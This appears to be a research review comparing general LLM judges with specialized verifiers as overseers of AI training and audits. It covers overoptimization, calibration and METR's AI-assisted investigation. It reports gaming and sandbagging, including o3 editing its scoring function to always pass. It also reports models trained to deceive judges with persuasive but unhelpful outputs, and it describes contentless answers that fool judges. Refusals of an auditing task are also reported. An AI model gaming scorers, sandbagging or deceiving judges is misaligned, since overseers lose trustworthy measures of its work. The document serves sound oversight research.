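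The three strongest models' errors overlapped by only 16% on average for reports and 21% for coding logs. Combining different models could therefore remove more errors than asking one model repeatedly, which stopped helping after three to five votes. Checking several requirements in one call saves money, but on coding logs, every model that Peng and colleagues tested this way became less accurate with four or five requirements per call, often by more than 10 points.

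No specialized verifier was included, although Peng and colleagues call for training some. The labels would take less time to produce than TASTE's. They took about 500 hours in total, or 12 minutes each.

Writing a checklist still takes judgment. Peng and colleagues used requirements that people had written or approved, and they dropped those that were ambiguous or a matter of taste. *RubricBench* found that general judges did far worse with requirements they wrote themselves than with ones people had written. For a safety proposal, deciding what to put on the checklist may take most of the effort.

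### AI analysts in a real investigation

In August 2026 METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, reported on the Hugging Face incident, a hack by a large group of AI agents. The agents left about 1,300 transcripts, often millions of tokens long, and about 1.2 million file fragments from a message board they weren't supposed to have. METR's small team couldn't read all this, so it delegated much of the analysis to other AI agents and spent about $400,000 on it (Hall and Thompson, 2026, *How reliably can AI audit AI?*).

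METR warned that these AI analysts were often unreliable and might have made errors that nobody caught. One of the models, GPT-5.6 Sol, often uncritically adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reviewing. Semafor describes a case where one AI analyst suggested that another had been too harsh on an attacker, partly because the attacker had "approval from the board," which was the agents' own unauthorized message board.

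Ryan Greenblatt, who did most of the transcript analysis, wrote that the analysts were about as capable as the agents they were studying, so a lack of general capability doesn't obviously explain these mistakes. METR couldn't measure how often its analysts were wrong because there was no answer key.

Hall and Thompson then tested AI auditors on transcripts that METR's reviewers had already labeled. Some contained *reward hacking*, where an agent cheats to get a high score. In one transcript, OpenAI's o3 edited the function that scored its work so that the work always passed. Others contained *sandbagging*, where an agent deliberately hides what it can do. At a 5% false-alarm rate, the strongest auditors caught nearly all the reward hacking and around 80% of the sandbagging. Two of Anthropic's newest models at the time, Fable 5 and Opus 5, refused the task under the original prompt.

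Hall and Thompson conclude that such auditors are useful for estimating how common misbehavior is, but that they aren't good enough when it is important to catch nearly every case. An auditor can miss cases and still give a good estimate if its error rates are known. If it flags a share $q$ of transcripts, with catch rate $c$ and false-alarm rate $f$, the true share of bad transcripts is:

$$p = \frac{q-f}{c-f}$$

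Suppose an auditor catches 80% of transcripts with sandbagging, wrongly flags 5% of those without it, and flags 8% of all transcripts. Then about 4% of all transcripts contain sandbagging. But this estimate assumes the auditor's error rates are the same on new transcripts as on the labeled ones. If it catches only 40% of sandbagging in the new transcripts, the true share is about 9%. If its false-alarm rate on them is 8%, there may be no sandbagging.

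The catch rate for sandbagging may not be the same in a real investigation. Researchers typically produced the test cases by telling a model to sabotage its task, then editing the instructions out of its written reasoning. A model that sandbags for its own reasons might do it less obviously. Auditors may also have to notice that some logs are missing, which a test on complete transcripts doesn't measure.

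### Manufacturing cases with known answers

The same method can supply training data. If researchers themselves give a model a secret or a bad habit, they know the right verdict without asking an expert.

MINT Research's *Alignment and Control* (2026) describes specialized auditing models, called oracles, that learn to interpret another model's *activations*, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text. In a test where the other model was hiding a secret word, one method recovered 21% of the words, compared with 4% for the best competing interpretability method. The oracles had trained only on activations from the original model, before anyone gave it a secret, so what they learned carried over to altered versions.

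Fornasiere and colleagues, whose work MINT Research discusses, question whether real audits would have such a clean starting point. Some unwanted behaviors appear during a model's first stage of training, so there may be no earlier version that is both capable and free of the behavior.

### Transluce's plan for a large specialized overseer

*Foundation Models for Oversight* (Steinhardt, 2026), from the research organization Transluce, proposes manufacturing training data on a much larger scale to train a model that answers questions about one particular "subject model." The questions include when the subject model sandbags, whether it has a goal it would deny if asked, whether it treats users differently after guessing who they are, and whether its written reasoning determines its answer.

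Each question becomes a short computer program that runs an experiment on the subject model. The program for sandbagging works like this:

1. It starts with a description of a type of task, such as moderately difficult coding problems.
2. A language model writes 20 tasks that fit the description.
3. The subject model does each task twice, once with a label saying that this is a safety evaluation and once without.
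4. Another language model rates the skill of each reply from 0 to 10.
5. The program reports whether the average rating was more than 1.5 points higher without the label, and then prints the description of the tasks.

The overseer trains by predicting what such programs print. Because the description comes last, the overseer has to work backward. For example, given that the subject model did worse when it seemed to be under evaluation, the overseer has to infer what kind of task the model was probably doing. Running the program gives the correct answer, so no person has to label anything.

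Transluce would get the programs by having a language model turn experiments from research papers into code. Steinhardt estimates that 10,000 papers with about 10 experiments each would give 100,000 programs. Running each on about 10,000 inputs would produce a billion training examples. If the language model misunderstands a paper, the example is still usable, because the training target is what the program printed.

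Some behaviors are so rare that an overseer would almost never find them by sampling likely cases. Transluce therefore plans a second stage that uses reinforcement learning. To find prompts that trigger a given behavior, the overseer proposes a distribution $q$ over prompts $x$ and responses $y$, and receives the reward:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim q}\big[\log P_0(x) + \log P_S(y \mid x) - \log q(x,y) + \lambda J(x,y)\big]$$

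The first term favors natural-sounding prompts, and the second favors responses the subject model is likely to give. The third favors variety, so the overseer doesn't keep proposing the same example. In the last term, $J$ is a language model's rating of whether the response shows the behavior, and $\lambda$ sets how much that rating counts. A final stage would teach the overseer to take questions in ordinary language and return a program, an explanation and proposed inputs, so a person could run the experiment and check the result.

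This overseer would be specialized but not small. Transluce plans to start with models of 1 to 8 billion parameters on a few separate tasks, then move to 8 to 30 billion on about 100 tasks, and finally to 30 to 100 billion. At the middle stage, it wants to see that training on many tasks improves performance on each one. At the final stage, the overseer should handle tasks without extra training for each.

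The July document is a plan and reports no results from a trained overseer. Steinhardt promised regular updates and set out the same goals in a September talk, *Oversight Foundation Models*.

Steinhardt writes that the training data can never be "wrong," which is true of what the programs print but less clearly true of what the output means. The sandbagging program defines "skill" by a rating model's scores. A subject model that gives shorter answers under evaluation might get lower ratings without hiding any ability, and one that recognizes evaluations from subtler clues might sandbag in both conditions and show no gap. Language models are also the judges in most of the other examples, including the reward above. The plan therefore replaces millions of expert verdicts with a smaller number of decisions about how to define each behavior and which judge to trust. People can at least inspect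 those decisions, since they are written in code.

A commenter on Transluce's earlier *Oversight assistants turning compute into understanding* asked how such overseers could learn about problems that nobody can easily verify, such as cheating subtle enough to fool expert programmers. Running more programs won't solve this problem if neither the code nor the judge can detect the cheating.

### Will the skill carry over?

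Manufactured cases are useful for training only if the overseer learns to recognize the behavior itself and not the way researchers produced it. This is most plausible when real and artificial examples look alike. For example, Xu and colleagues trained their FARE judges partly on faulty tool calls, and an extra argument is the same error whether a researcher inserted it or a model added it by mistake. Deliberate deception, however, could look very different when a model is following an instruction than when it is pursuing a goal of its own.

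General reasoning depends on a different kind of transfer, in which a model applies everything it learned in training to a question on which nobody has checked it. This seems to work well when the requirements are explicit. It works less well when the judge has to guess what experts value, as in TASTE, or decide whether an agent's excuse is good, as in METR's investigation.

Developers can train a model on easy cases that people can label and hope it generalizes to hard ones, use methods that draw out what a model already knows without labels, or combine the two. In *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested both approaches, and combinations of them, on datasets designed to reproduce three realistic difficulties. Some combinations sometimes did better, but no method was reliable on all three.

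For now, the case for manufactured data is strongest for narrow behaviors that leave visible evidence, and the case for general judges is strongest for new questions that people can spell out. Either way, developers need some real cases to test the overseer, though far fewer than they would need to train one. About 60 confirmed cases are enough to measure a catch rate near 80% to within 10 points. Reviewers could probably collect that many cases of cheating on coding tasks. Finding 60 cases of sandbagging that no one asked for could be difficult, because a model that sandbags well leaves little for reviewers to confirm.

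## Which is harder to fool?

Specialized verifiers generally resist crude tricks better than general judges, especially after training on examples of those tricks. But neither kind has reliably resisted a model that trains for many steps to raise the score it receives from them. In one experiment, an 8-billion-parameter model trained against a small specialized judge learned to write outputs that deceived both that judge and two stronger general judges.

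### Fixed inputs and training pressure

Researchers can test an overseer by writing a fixed set of misleading answers and counting how many it accepts. *BELLS-O* ran this kind of test with jailbreaks, and the dedicated detectors' main weakness there was false alarms. Researchers can also train a model to raise the overseer's score and check whether the model's answers really improve.

Training is a harder test than a fixed list of inputs because the overseer sees far more answers, and the answers adapt to its mistakes. An overseer that wrongly accepts one bad answer in 1,000 would probably get a perfect score on a list of 50 fixed inputs. But a single training run in one of the experiments below produces 76,800 answers, so the same overseer could make dozens of mistakes, and each one would tend to make similar answers more common.

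### Overoptimization

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured what happens when a model keeps optimizing against an imperfect overseer. Collecting enough human judgments was too expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the gold-standard judge. They had it label 100,000 pairs of answers and trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. They then optimized a language model against each smaller reward model. The smaller model's scores for the language model's answers kept rising, while the gold-standard model's scores rose at first and then fell.

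How far this goes depends on how much the language model has changed. Gao and colleagues measured the change by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the new model gives every answer the same probability as the original and grows as the two diverge. If $d$ is the square root of the divergence, the gain in the gold standard's score is roughly:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}N} = d(\alpha - \beta d) \qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

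Here $\alpha$ describes how quickly quality improves at first, and $\beta$ how strongly overoptimization then reduces it. In the best-of-N formula, quality peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and the gain disappears at $d = \alpha/\beta$, where the divergence is four times as large. Best-of-N reaches that point slowly because its divergence is only $\log N - (N-1)/N$. If quality peaked at 55 candidate answers, the gain would disappear at about 490,000. In reinforcement learning, by contrast, divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps, although it took more divergence than in best-of-N to have the same effect.

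Random errors explain part of this. Suppose the overseer's score is the true quality $X$ plus independent noise $Z$, and both follow a bell curve. Choosing high-scoring answers then selects partly for quality and partly for lucky noise, and the share of the apparent gain that is real is:

$$\frac{\text{Var}(X)}{\text{Var}(X)+\text{Var}(Z)}$$

If the two variances are equal, half of the gain in score is a gain in true quality. Under this model, true quality keeps rising, but more slowly than the score. For quality to fall, the overseer's errors must follow some other pattern, such as being worst on the unusual answers that training eventually produces.

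Larger reward models and more labels both helped. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models barely beat chance. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how much extra labels are worth. They used a gold standard with 70 billion parameters, reward models with 0.6 to 4 billion, and up to 300,000 comparisons. In their theory, the achievable gain is at most about:

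$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(pM)\}}$$

$M$ is the number of comparisons, $p$ is the share of possible answers relevant to a given prompt, $\sigma$ is the spread in true quality, and $K$ is the divergence the developer allows. Once $K$ exceeds $\log(pM)$, further optimization can't be expected to help and may do harm. The achievable gain grows with the square root of $\log(pM)$, so raising $pM$ from a thousand to a million doubles the safe limit, from 6.9 to 13.8, but raises the gain by only 41%. The paper's experiments closely fit this pattern. More comparisons therefore make an overseer safer to optimize against, but the returns diminish very quickly.

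### Answers with no content

*One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a much cruder weakness, discovered when a training run collapsed. A general judge, Qwen2.5-72B, was comparing a model's answers with reference answers. The model's answers shrank to fewer than 30 tokens and contained only an introduction to a solution, yet the judge kept marking them correct.

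Zhao and colleagues then tried ten responses that contained no answer, such as a single punctuation mark or a stock opening phrase, on five sets of questions. Every overseer had the reference answer in its prompt, so it only had to detect that the response didn't contain one. The table shows how often each overseer accepted these responses. The worst case is the highest rate for any one response on any one set of questions.

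| Overseer | Kind | Average accepted | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | General | 80.6% | 95.1% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | General | 66.8% | 90.9% |
| GPT-4o | General | 14.6% | 53.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | General | 12.6% | 31.0% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | General | 12.4% | 57.7% |
| o1 | General | 6.0% | 37.3% |
| Omni-Judge | Specialized | 14.3% | 54.1% |
| General-Verifier | Specialized | 9.7% | 87.0% |
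| Multi-sub RM | Specialized | 1.1% | 11.5% |
| Master-RM-7B | Specialized, repaired | 0.1% | 2.9% |

The specialized verifiers were harder to fool on the whole, but the two groups' results overlap. General-Verifier was fooled at a low rate on average, but one response fooled it on 87% of the questions in one set.

Larger general judges weren't consistently harder to fool. Among Qwen2.5 models, the smallest, with 0.5 billion parameters, accepted the fewest contentless answers, but its verdicts on ordinary answers hardly agreed with human verdicts. The models with 7 and 14 billion parameters agreed well with humans and accepted fairly few contentless answers. The models with 32 and 72 billion accepted more. Zhao and colleagues offer only a preliminary hypothesis about why.

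To build Master-RM-7B, they started with 160,000 labeled answers. They had GPT-4o mini write new solutions to 20,000 of the questions and kept only the first sentence of each, which usually contains no real work. They labeled these sentences as incorrect answers, added them to the original data and trained Qwen2.5-7B on the result. None of the ten test responses appeared among the added sentences, and none of the additions was just a punctuation mark, so the verifier had learned something more general than a list of banned strings.

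The extra examples didn't make the verifier worse at judging ordinary answers. On 500 of them, its chance-corrected agreement with human labels was 0.90 out of 1, the same as GPT-4o's, while the untrained Qwen2.5-7B scored 0.80. However, the extra examples account for only part of the verifier's resistance. Multi-sub RM started from the same 7-billion-parameter model and was trained on the original 160,000 examples without the fragments. That training alone cut average acceptance from 12.6% to 1.1%, and adding the fragments removed most of the remaining acceptance.

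Newer general models can still have this weakness. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, tested 14 contentless or manipulative answers on 471 math problems. Qwen3.8-27B, released in 2026, accepted each of them on at most 1.5% of problems. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, released the same year by the same developer, rejected nearly all of them but accepted one on 84.7% of problems. Without that one answer, the test would have made the two models look equally safe. The specialized verifier xVerify, with 0.5 billion parameters, accepted each of the 14 on at most 0.4% of problems. The strictness that hurt a larger xVerify model in *VerifyBench* may help this one here.

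### Which weaknesses training finds

A judge's weakness matters in training only if the overseen model produces answers that exploit it. Lyu and colleagues therefore multiply how often the starting model produces a type of bad answer by how often the judge accepts it. They call the result *exposure*, the number of times per training step that the judge would reward that type of answer. With 256 answers per step, a trick that appears in 4% of answers and passes 60% of the time is rewarded about six times per step. A trick that appears in 1% of answers and passes 90% of the time is rewarded only about twice, so the model will probably find the first trick sooner even though the judge is more vulnerable to the second.

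Across 36 main training runs with seven judges, the model learned to exploit its judge in 12. In all 12, the first trick it adopted was the one with the highest exposure. The trick that the judge accepted most often came first in only 6. No run against xVerify ended in exploitation. Even if 4% of answers used a trick that xVerify accepts 0.4% of the time, the model would be rewarded for it only about once every 24 steps.

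Accuracy on ordinary answers was a poor guide to how easily a verifier could be fooled. One verifier with 1.5 billion parameters was 97.9% accurate, compared with 93.3% for the model it was trained from. Yet on hard problems, the trained verifier was fooled in all three runs and the original model in only one. The trained verifier also accepted two of the contentless answers on more than 60% of problems, compared with 13% and 37% for the original model. Specialization can evidently make an overseer either easier or harder to fool, depending on its training data.

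All the exploitation happened on hard problems. There, a trick that the overseer accepts may be the only answer in its GRPO group to get any reward. It then gets about 2.6 times as much reinforcement as it would on an easy problem. This is bad for oversight because developers most need a reliable overseer on tasks the model can't yet solve without tricks.

These runs were somewhat artificial because Lyu and colleagues had to plant such tricks in the earlier training data of the model being trained. That model had only 1.5 billion parameters and almost never produced the tricks on its own (19 cases in 174,760 answers). Without the planted examples, no exploitation appeared within 300 steps.

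Judges can also fail without any strange-looking answers. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained small models on grade-school math against general judges that saw no reference answer and gave a yes-or-no verdict without reasoning. These are the results for a model with 0.5 billion parameters after 150 steps, on problems kept out of training:

| Judge | Answers accepted | Answers correct |
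|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 68% → 100% | 33% → 9% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 57% → 91% | 33% → 25% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 47% → 58% | 33% → 33% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 59% → 94% | 33% → 21% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 60% → 88% | 33% → 30% |

The wrong answers that passed were mostly fluent, ordinary solutions. One was right at every step except the last addition. Screening for answers with no content wouldn't catch solutions like these.

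Within each family, the larger judge was harder to fool, but judges of similar size from different families varied a lot. By late in training, the Qwen judge accepted 37% of the wrong answers it would originally have rejected, the Llama judge 67% and the OLMo judge 85%. The Qwen 7B judge didn't necessarily cause the flat accuracy under it, because the 0.5-billion-parameter model didn't clearly improve when Wang used the correct answers to reward it either. A 1.5-billion-parameter model gained about 5 points that way but made no clear gain under any of the judges.

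### The Meta and Yale experiment

*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues at Meta and Yale, 2026) compares small judges when models are trained to earn high scores from them. It covers general requests, such as essays and advice, where no program can check the answer. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, a large general model, served as the gold-standard judge and scored answers from 0 to 9.

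Liu and colleagues trained Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters as judges, using about 164,000 of the gold standard's scores. Some judges output a score immediately, while others reason before scoring. The reasoning judges first learned to imitate the gold standard's written reasoning, a step called *distillation*, and then went through reinforcement learning that rewarded scores close to the gold standard's. Each judge then supervised the training of three language models with 4 to 8 billion parameters for up to 1,200 steps. The gold standard, which took no part in that training, scored the resulting models' responses to 1,000 new prompts.

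The models exploited every judge that didn't reason. Most eventually got the maximum score from their own judge, while their score from the gold standard collapsed. With larger judges, the gold standard's score peaked higher and collapsed later, but it collapsed even with the judge that had 14 billion parameters.

Models trained against the reasoning judges with 4 and 8 billion parameters learned to deceive the gold standard. The problem looked solved at first, because the gold standard's scores rose slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then shot up, with no collapse. But when Liu and colleagues read the outputs, they found that these didn't do what the user had asked and were written to convince a judge that they deserved a high score. One model, trained from Llama 3.1 8B against the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge, used the same strategy consistently across 100 examples they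 inspected.

The deception carried over to another judge and another kind of test. Arena-Hard is a benchmark on which GPT-4.1 compares each model's answers with those of a fixed baseline model. On its creative writing prompts, the deceptive 8-billion-parameter model scored 89.6%, between Gemini 2.5 at 85.2% and o3 at 92.4%. It scored only 39.1% on the benchmark's hard technical prompts. Another deceptive model, trained against an 8-billion-parameter reasoning judge that compared answers in pairs, scored 90.8% on creative writing and 86.2% on the hard prompts.

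Nothing in the judges' benchmark results would have predicted this. Agreement with the gold standard is on a scale where 100 is perfect and 0 is chance:

| Judge | Agreement | Result of training against it |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | Gold standard's score collapses |
| 14B, no reasoning, with rubrics | 89.7 | Gold standard's score collapses |
| 8B, reasoning, no distillation | 86.0 | Gold standard's score collapses |
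| 4B, reasoning, with distillation | 85.9 | Gold standard gives high scores to deceptive outputs |
| 8B, reasoning, with distillation | 89.3 | Gold standard gives high scores to deceptive outputs |

The 14-billion-parameter judge without reasoning and the 8-billion-parameter reasoning judge, third and fourth in the table, were only 1.5 points apart on the agreement test, yet training against them led to opposite results according to the gold standard. The test consists of ordinary answers, but the judges differed in how they handled answers that no ordinary model would write.

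Distillation may explain the difference. A judge that imitates the gold standard's reasoning could also pick up its weaknesses, so a trick that fools the small judge would probably also fool the large one. A judge trained only to match the scores would have its own weaknesses, and tricks that exploit them might not fool the gold standard. Liu and colleagues didn't test this explanation directly, and it doesn't fully account for GPT-4.1, which wasn't used to train any of the judges.

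Specialized training still made a difference. When Liu and colleagues used the original Qwen3-4B as a reasoning judge, without training it on the gold standard's labels, the models' scores from that judge rose quickly, but their scores from the gold standard improved only a little. But the large general judges were no safeguard either. A developer who used gpt-oss-120b to audit training under the small reasoning judges would have seen what looked like excellent progress. People found the problem by reading the outputs.

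### More reasoning, rubrics and better prompts

Longer reasoning made the trained judges more accurate. Liu and colleagues compared three versions of the 8-billion-parameter judge, which averaged about 43, 200 and 982 tokens of reasoning. Their agreement with the gold standard was 79.9, 86.0 and 89.3, respectively. Models trained against the version that reasoned least collapsed most severely. When the judge reasoned more, the gold standard gave the models higher scores, but at the highest setting the models got those scores through deception. At 1.7 billion parameters, reasoning made the collapse milder but didn't prevent it.

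Step-by-step reasoning does not reliably stop judges from accepting contentless answers. Zhao and colleagues had judges reason step by step and take a majority vote over five attempts. Qwen2.5-72B's average acceptance rate for these answers fell from 66.8% to 50.9%, but Qwen2.5-7B's rose from 12.6% to 40.4%.

Rubrics raised the 14-billion-parameter judge's benchmark score but did not stop the models trained against it from exploiting it. Liu and colleagues had the gold standard write a rubric for each request and gave it to the judge, both in the judge's own training and in use. The judge's agreement rose from 87.8 to 89.7, the highest of any judge that scored single answers.

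Warnings in the prompt didn't work either. The judges' standard prompt already included instructions to look for answers crafted to win a high score and to rate those answers very poorly. After discovering the deceptive strategy, Liu and colleagues rewrote the gold-standard model's prompt to target it and added rules to the model's system instructions. They made several attempts, but the model still failed to recognize the deception.

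A simpler change is to remove the question from the prompt, so the judge sees only the response and the reference answer. When Zhao and colleagues tried this on grade-school math, Qwen2.5-72B accepted 0% of contentless answers, down from 87.6%. On broader reasoning questions, the rate fell only from 62.3% to 50.1%, and there the judge often needs the question to decide whether an answer is right.

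### Limiting or redirecting the training

Developers can use a KL penalty, which penalizes a model for moving too far from its starting point. Gao and colleagues found that this worked much like stopping training early and gave no better trade-off between divergence and true quality. Liu and colleagues tried four penalty strengths with their 14-billion-parameter judge, and the models exploited the judge at every strength. Stopping early can work, but the developer has to know when true quality peaks, which is difficult because developers usually rely on an AI judge when true quality is hard to measure.

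The narrowest overseers are programs that test a stated constraint, such as whether a response contains exactly five numbers. No argument can persuade such a program, but a model can satisfy it while barely answering the request. *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (Yoon, Seo and colleagues, 2026) reports what happened when five small models were trained on these programs' verdicts. The average share of prompts on which the models met the constraints rose from 27.0% to 44.9%, but the quality of their responses, as rated by GPT-5.6 Sol, fell from 4.51 to 2.96 out of 10.

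Yoon and colleagues added a bonus for responses that the original model rated as plausible answers to the request alone. Rewarding plausibility by itself made models repeat themselves, because repetition is easy to predict, so they set a range for each prompt based on how plausible the original model's own responses were with and without the constraint. Responses that meet a constraint and fall within the range earn the bonus, while those above it earn nothing at all. Quality then stayed at 4.59, but the share of prompts on which the models met the constraints rose only to 34.6%, a gain less than half as large as the original one.

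A second model can also help the judge by pointing out mistakes. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model of the same class as Gemini 2.5 Flash on competition-style math, with the weaker general model Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as a fixed judge. When the judge worked alone, its scores for the model rose while the model's accuracy eventually fell. The judge's written checks also became more superficial, shrinking from about 3,000 words to 500.

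Kenton and colleagues then trained the same model to play a critic as well, rewarding it for convincing the judge that the solution was wrong. The judge's verdicts stayed reliable for much longer, and accuracy held near its peak instead of declining. Peak accuracy rose from 72.6% to 74.7%. Training with the correct answers reached 77.3%, so adding the critic closed about 45% of the gap.

The critic could exploit the judge too. In early experiments, it wrote longer and longer objections and won almost every time, because the judge favored length. Kenton and colleagues had to limit objections to 50–150 words. That limit also stops a critic from fully explaining a subtle error. They think a critic will exploit the judge by default unless developers restrict it. Critics that didn't train alongside the model brought little or no benefit. Having the judge compare two solutions sped up the exploitation,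 and making the model write numbered steps lowered its accuracy.

### Retraining on failures

Zhao and colleagues' repaired verifier shows how well retraining can work against a known kind of trick. The retraining needed only 20,000 extra examples, which a cheap model could write, and the verifier generalized to contentless answers it hadn't seen. But the method depends on someone recognizing the failures and labeling them correctly, which is much harder for a fluent solution with one wrong sum than for an answer with no content. In the Meta and Yale experiment, even the gold standard would have labeled the deceptive outputs as good.

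Fixing one weakness can also lead the model to exploit another. Lyu and colleagues repeated two of their runs with a rule that rejected the trick the model had adopted first. Exploitation began only 10 and 20 steps later, with a different trick. In two other runs, they blocked the trick that the judge accepted most often. This didn't change which trick the model adopted, because it had been using a different one all along. Developers could at least learn which weakness to repair first by measuring exposure before training, but only for tricks they already know to look for.

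## Which knows when it is likely to be wrong?

Neither kind reliably indicates when it is likely to be wrong. A reward model's scores aren't probabilities, and general judges are usually much more confident than their accuracy justifies. Calibrating either kind on about a hundred labeled cases can correct most of this, but the calibration can fail when the problems or the overseen model change. It also can't help an overseer whose confidence is no higher when its verdicts are right than when they are wrong.

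### Measuring calibration

The usual measure is *expected calibration error*. Researchers sort verdicts into bins by confidence, often ten of them, and compare the average confidence in each bin with the share of verdicts that were right. If bin $b$ holds $n_b$ of the $n$ verdicts, the error is:

$$\sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}\,\big|\text{accuracy}_b - \text{confidence}_b\big|$$

The *Brier score* is the average squared difference between each probability $p_i$ and the outcome $y_i$, which is 1 for right and 0 for wrong. Lower is better for both measures. Suppose an overseer gives ten answers a 0.9 probability of being correct, and six of them are. The calibration error is 0.3, and the Brier score is:

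$$\frac{6\,(0.9-1)^2 + 4\,(0.9-0)^2}{10} = 0.33$$

If the overseer gave all ten answers 0.6 instead, its calibration error would be zero and its Brier score would be 0.24, but its scores wouldn't separate the correct answers from the wrong ones. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) points out that anyone can get zero calibration error this way, by always stating the overall accuracy. If the overseer gave the six correct answers 0.9 and the four wrong ones 0.1, its calibration error would rise to 0.1, but its Brier score would improve to 0.01.

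Many papers therefore also report the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen correct case gets a higher probability than a randomly chosen incorrect one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

Developers can recalibrate an overseer with *Platt scaling*, which adjusts every probability $p$ using two numbers, $a$ and $b$, fitted on labeled cases:

$$p' = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}, \qquad z = a \ln\frac{p}{1-p} + b$$

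A smaller $a$ pulls probabilities toward the middle, and $b$ shifts them all up or down. A simpler method, *temperature scaling*, adjusts only $a$. As long as $a$ is positive, the ranking of the cases stays the same. Platt scaling could turn the first overseer's 0.9 into 0.6, but it could not separate the six correct answers from the four wrong ones.

### Why a reward score isn't a probability

Because only score gaps matter in Bradley–Terry training, anyone could add a constant $c(x)$ to every score for prompt $x$, with a different constant for each prompt, and every predicted preference would stay the same:

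$$\frac{e^{r(x,y_1)+c(x)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)+c(x)} + e^{r(x,y_2)+c(x)}} = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}}$$

Suppose the best answer to one prompt scores 3 and the best answer to another scores 1. Adding 5 to every score for the second prompt reverses the order of these two answers, but the new scores fit the training data equally well. Since training doesn't determine which order is right, a developer can't assume that one threshold will separate good answers from bad ones across prompts. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) concludes that uses such as safety filtering need an extra calibration step.

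In practice the scores aren't completely arbitrary, because the same network produces them for every prompt. Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026), in *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, tested the 8-billion-parameter Skywork reward model on single answers to different questions. The AUROC was 0.71, so the scores carried some information across prompts. But when they converted the raw scores directly to probabilities, the model predicted 0.90 where the true rate was 0.47. Platt scaling with 100 labels cut the calibration error from 0.455 to 0.073.

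The Ties part of RewardBench 2 partly checks what the gaps between scores mean, because it tests their size as well as the ranking. If a prompt asks for a color of the rainbow, a reward model might score "red" 5.0, "green" 3.0 and "pink" 2.0. The ranking is correct, but the gap between the two right answers is 2.0, while the gap between "green" and the wrong answer is only 1.0. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the scores also imply an 88% preference for red over green, which is far too strong when both answers are correct.

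Malik and colleagues trained reward models from several starting models on the same mix of preference data. The Ties score rose from 76.4 to 88.3 when they moved from an 8-billion-parameter Llama to one with 70 billion. But a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 87.6, so choosing the right starting model helped nearly as much as the extra size. The Ties score doesn't measure whether a reward model's scores are comparable across prompts. The test compares answers only within a question, so adding a constant to all of a question's scores wouldn't change the result.

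### How overconfident are general judges?

Before a judge writes "A" or "B" as its verdict, it computes a probability for each possible token, and researchers can read the probability of the verdict token as the judge's confidence. They can also ask the judge to state its confidence, or run it several times and count how often it gives the same verdict. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) warns that a model can be well calibrated on one of these measures and badly calibrated on another.

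Tian, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge*, tried all three on JudgeBench. These are some of the calibration errors:

| Judge | Accuracy | Stated confidence | Token probability | Agreement over ten runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 77% | 0.12 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 64% | 0.18 | – | 0.35 |
| GPT-4.1 | 63% | 0.26 | 0.34 | 0.35 |
| GPT-4o | 50% | 0.39 | 0.45 | 0.47 |
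| Llama 3.3 70B | 42% | 0.47 | 0.54 | 0.54 |

GPT-4.1's token probabilities must have averaged about 98%, although it was right only 63% of the time. Asking it to state its confidence reduced this overconfidence but did not eliminate it. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons at length before answering, was the main exception to the overconfidence.

The size of these gaps is less certain than their direction. Several judges scored well below 50% on a choice between two answers, so the scoring probably counted something besides wrong choices as errors.

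*When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) reports a similar pattern on 490 pairs of answers. When the judge's token probability for the first answer averaged 0.98, that answer was better only 61% of the time. Asking the judge directly for a probability cut the average error from 0.27 to 0.12. The judge also gave ranges meant to contain the true score 95% of the time, but only 74% of them did.

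Recalibration can't do much with token probabilities that barely vary. In *VERDI* (2026), by Qi, Dantsev and Sun, GPT-4.1 mini gave its verdict a probability above 0.999 in at least 99% of cases on public tests of fact-checking and summary accuracy. One likely reason is that the judge writes its analysis before its verdict, so the token probability mostly shows whether the verdict follows from the analysis, even if the analysis is wrong. For three Qwen3.5 judges with 4, 9 and 27 billion parameters, the AUROC was between 0.32 and 0.49, so they tended to be more confident when they were wrong.

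Qi and colleagues got a better signal from the judge's written analysis. Their method measures how many of the judge's steps agree with its verdict, how one-sided its findings are and whether its quotations appear in the source document. A small model fitted on labeled cases then combines these measures. The AUROC rose to between 0.72 and 0.91 for GPT-4.1 mini and between 0.56 and 0.70 for the Qwen judges. The method worked best for factual checks. On a test of whether a text promised too much, it did slightly worse than guessing and worse than stated confidence.

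### Are newer models better at stating their confidence?

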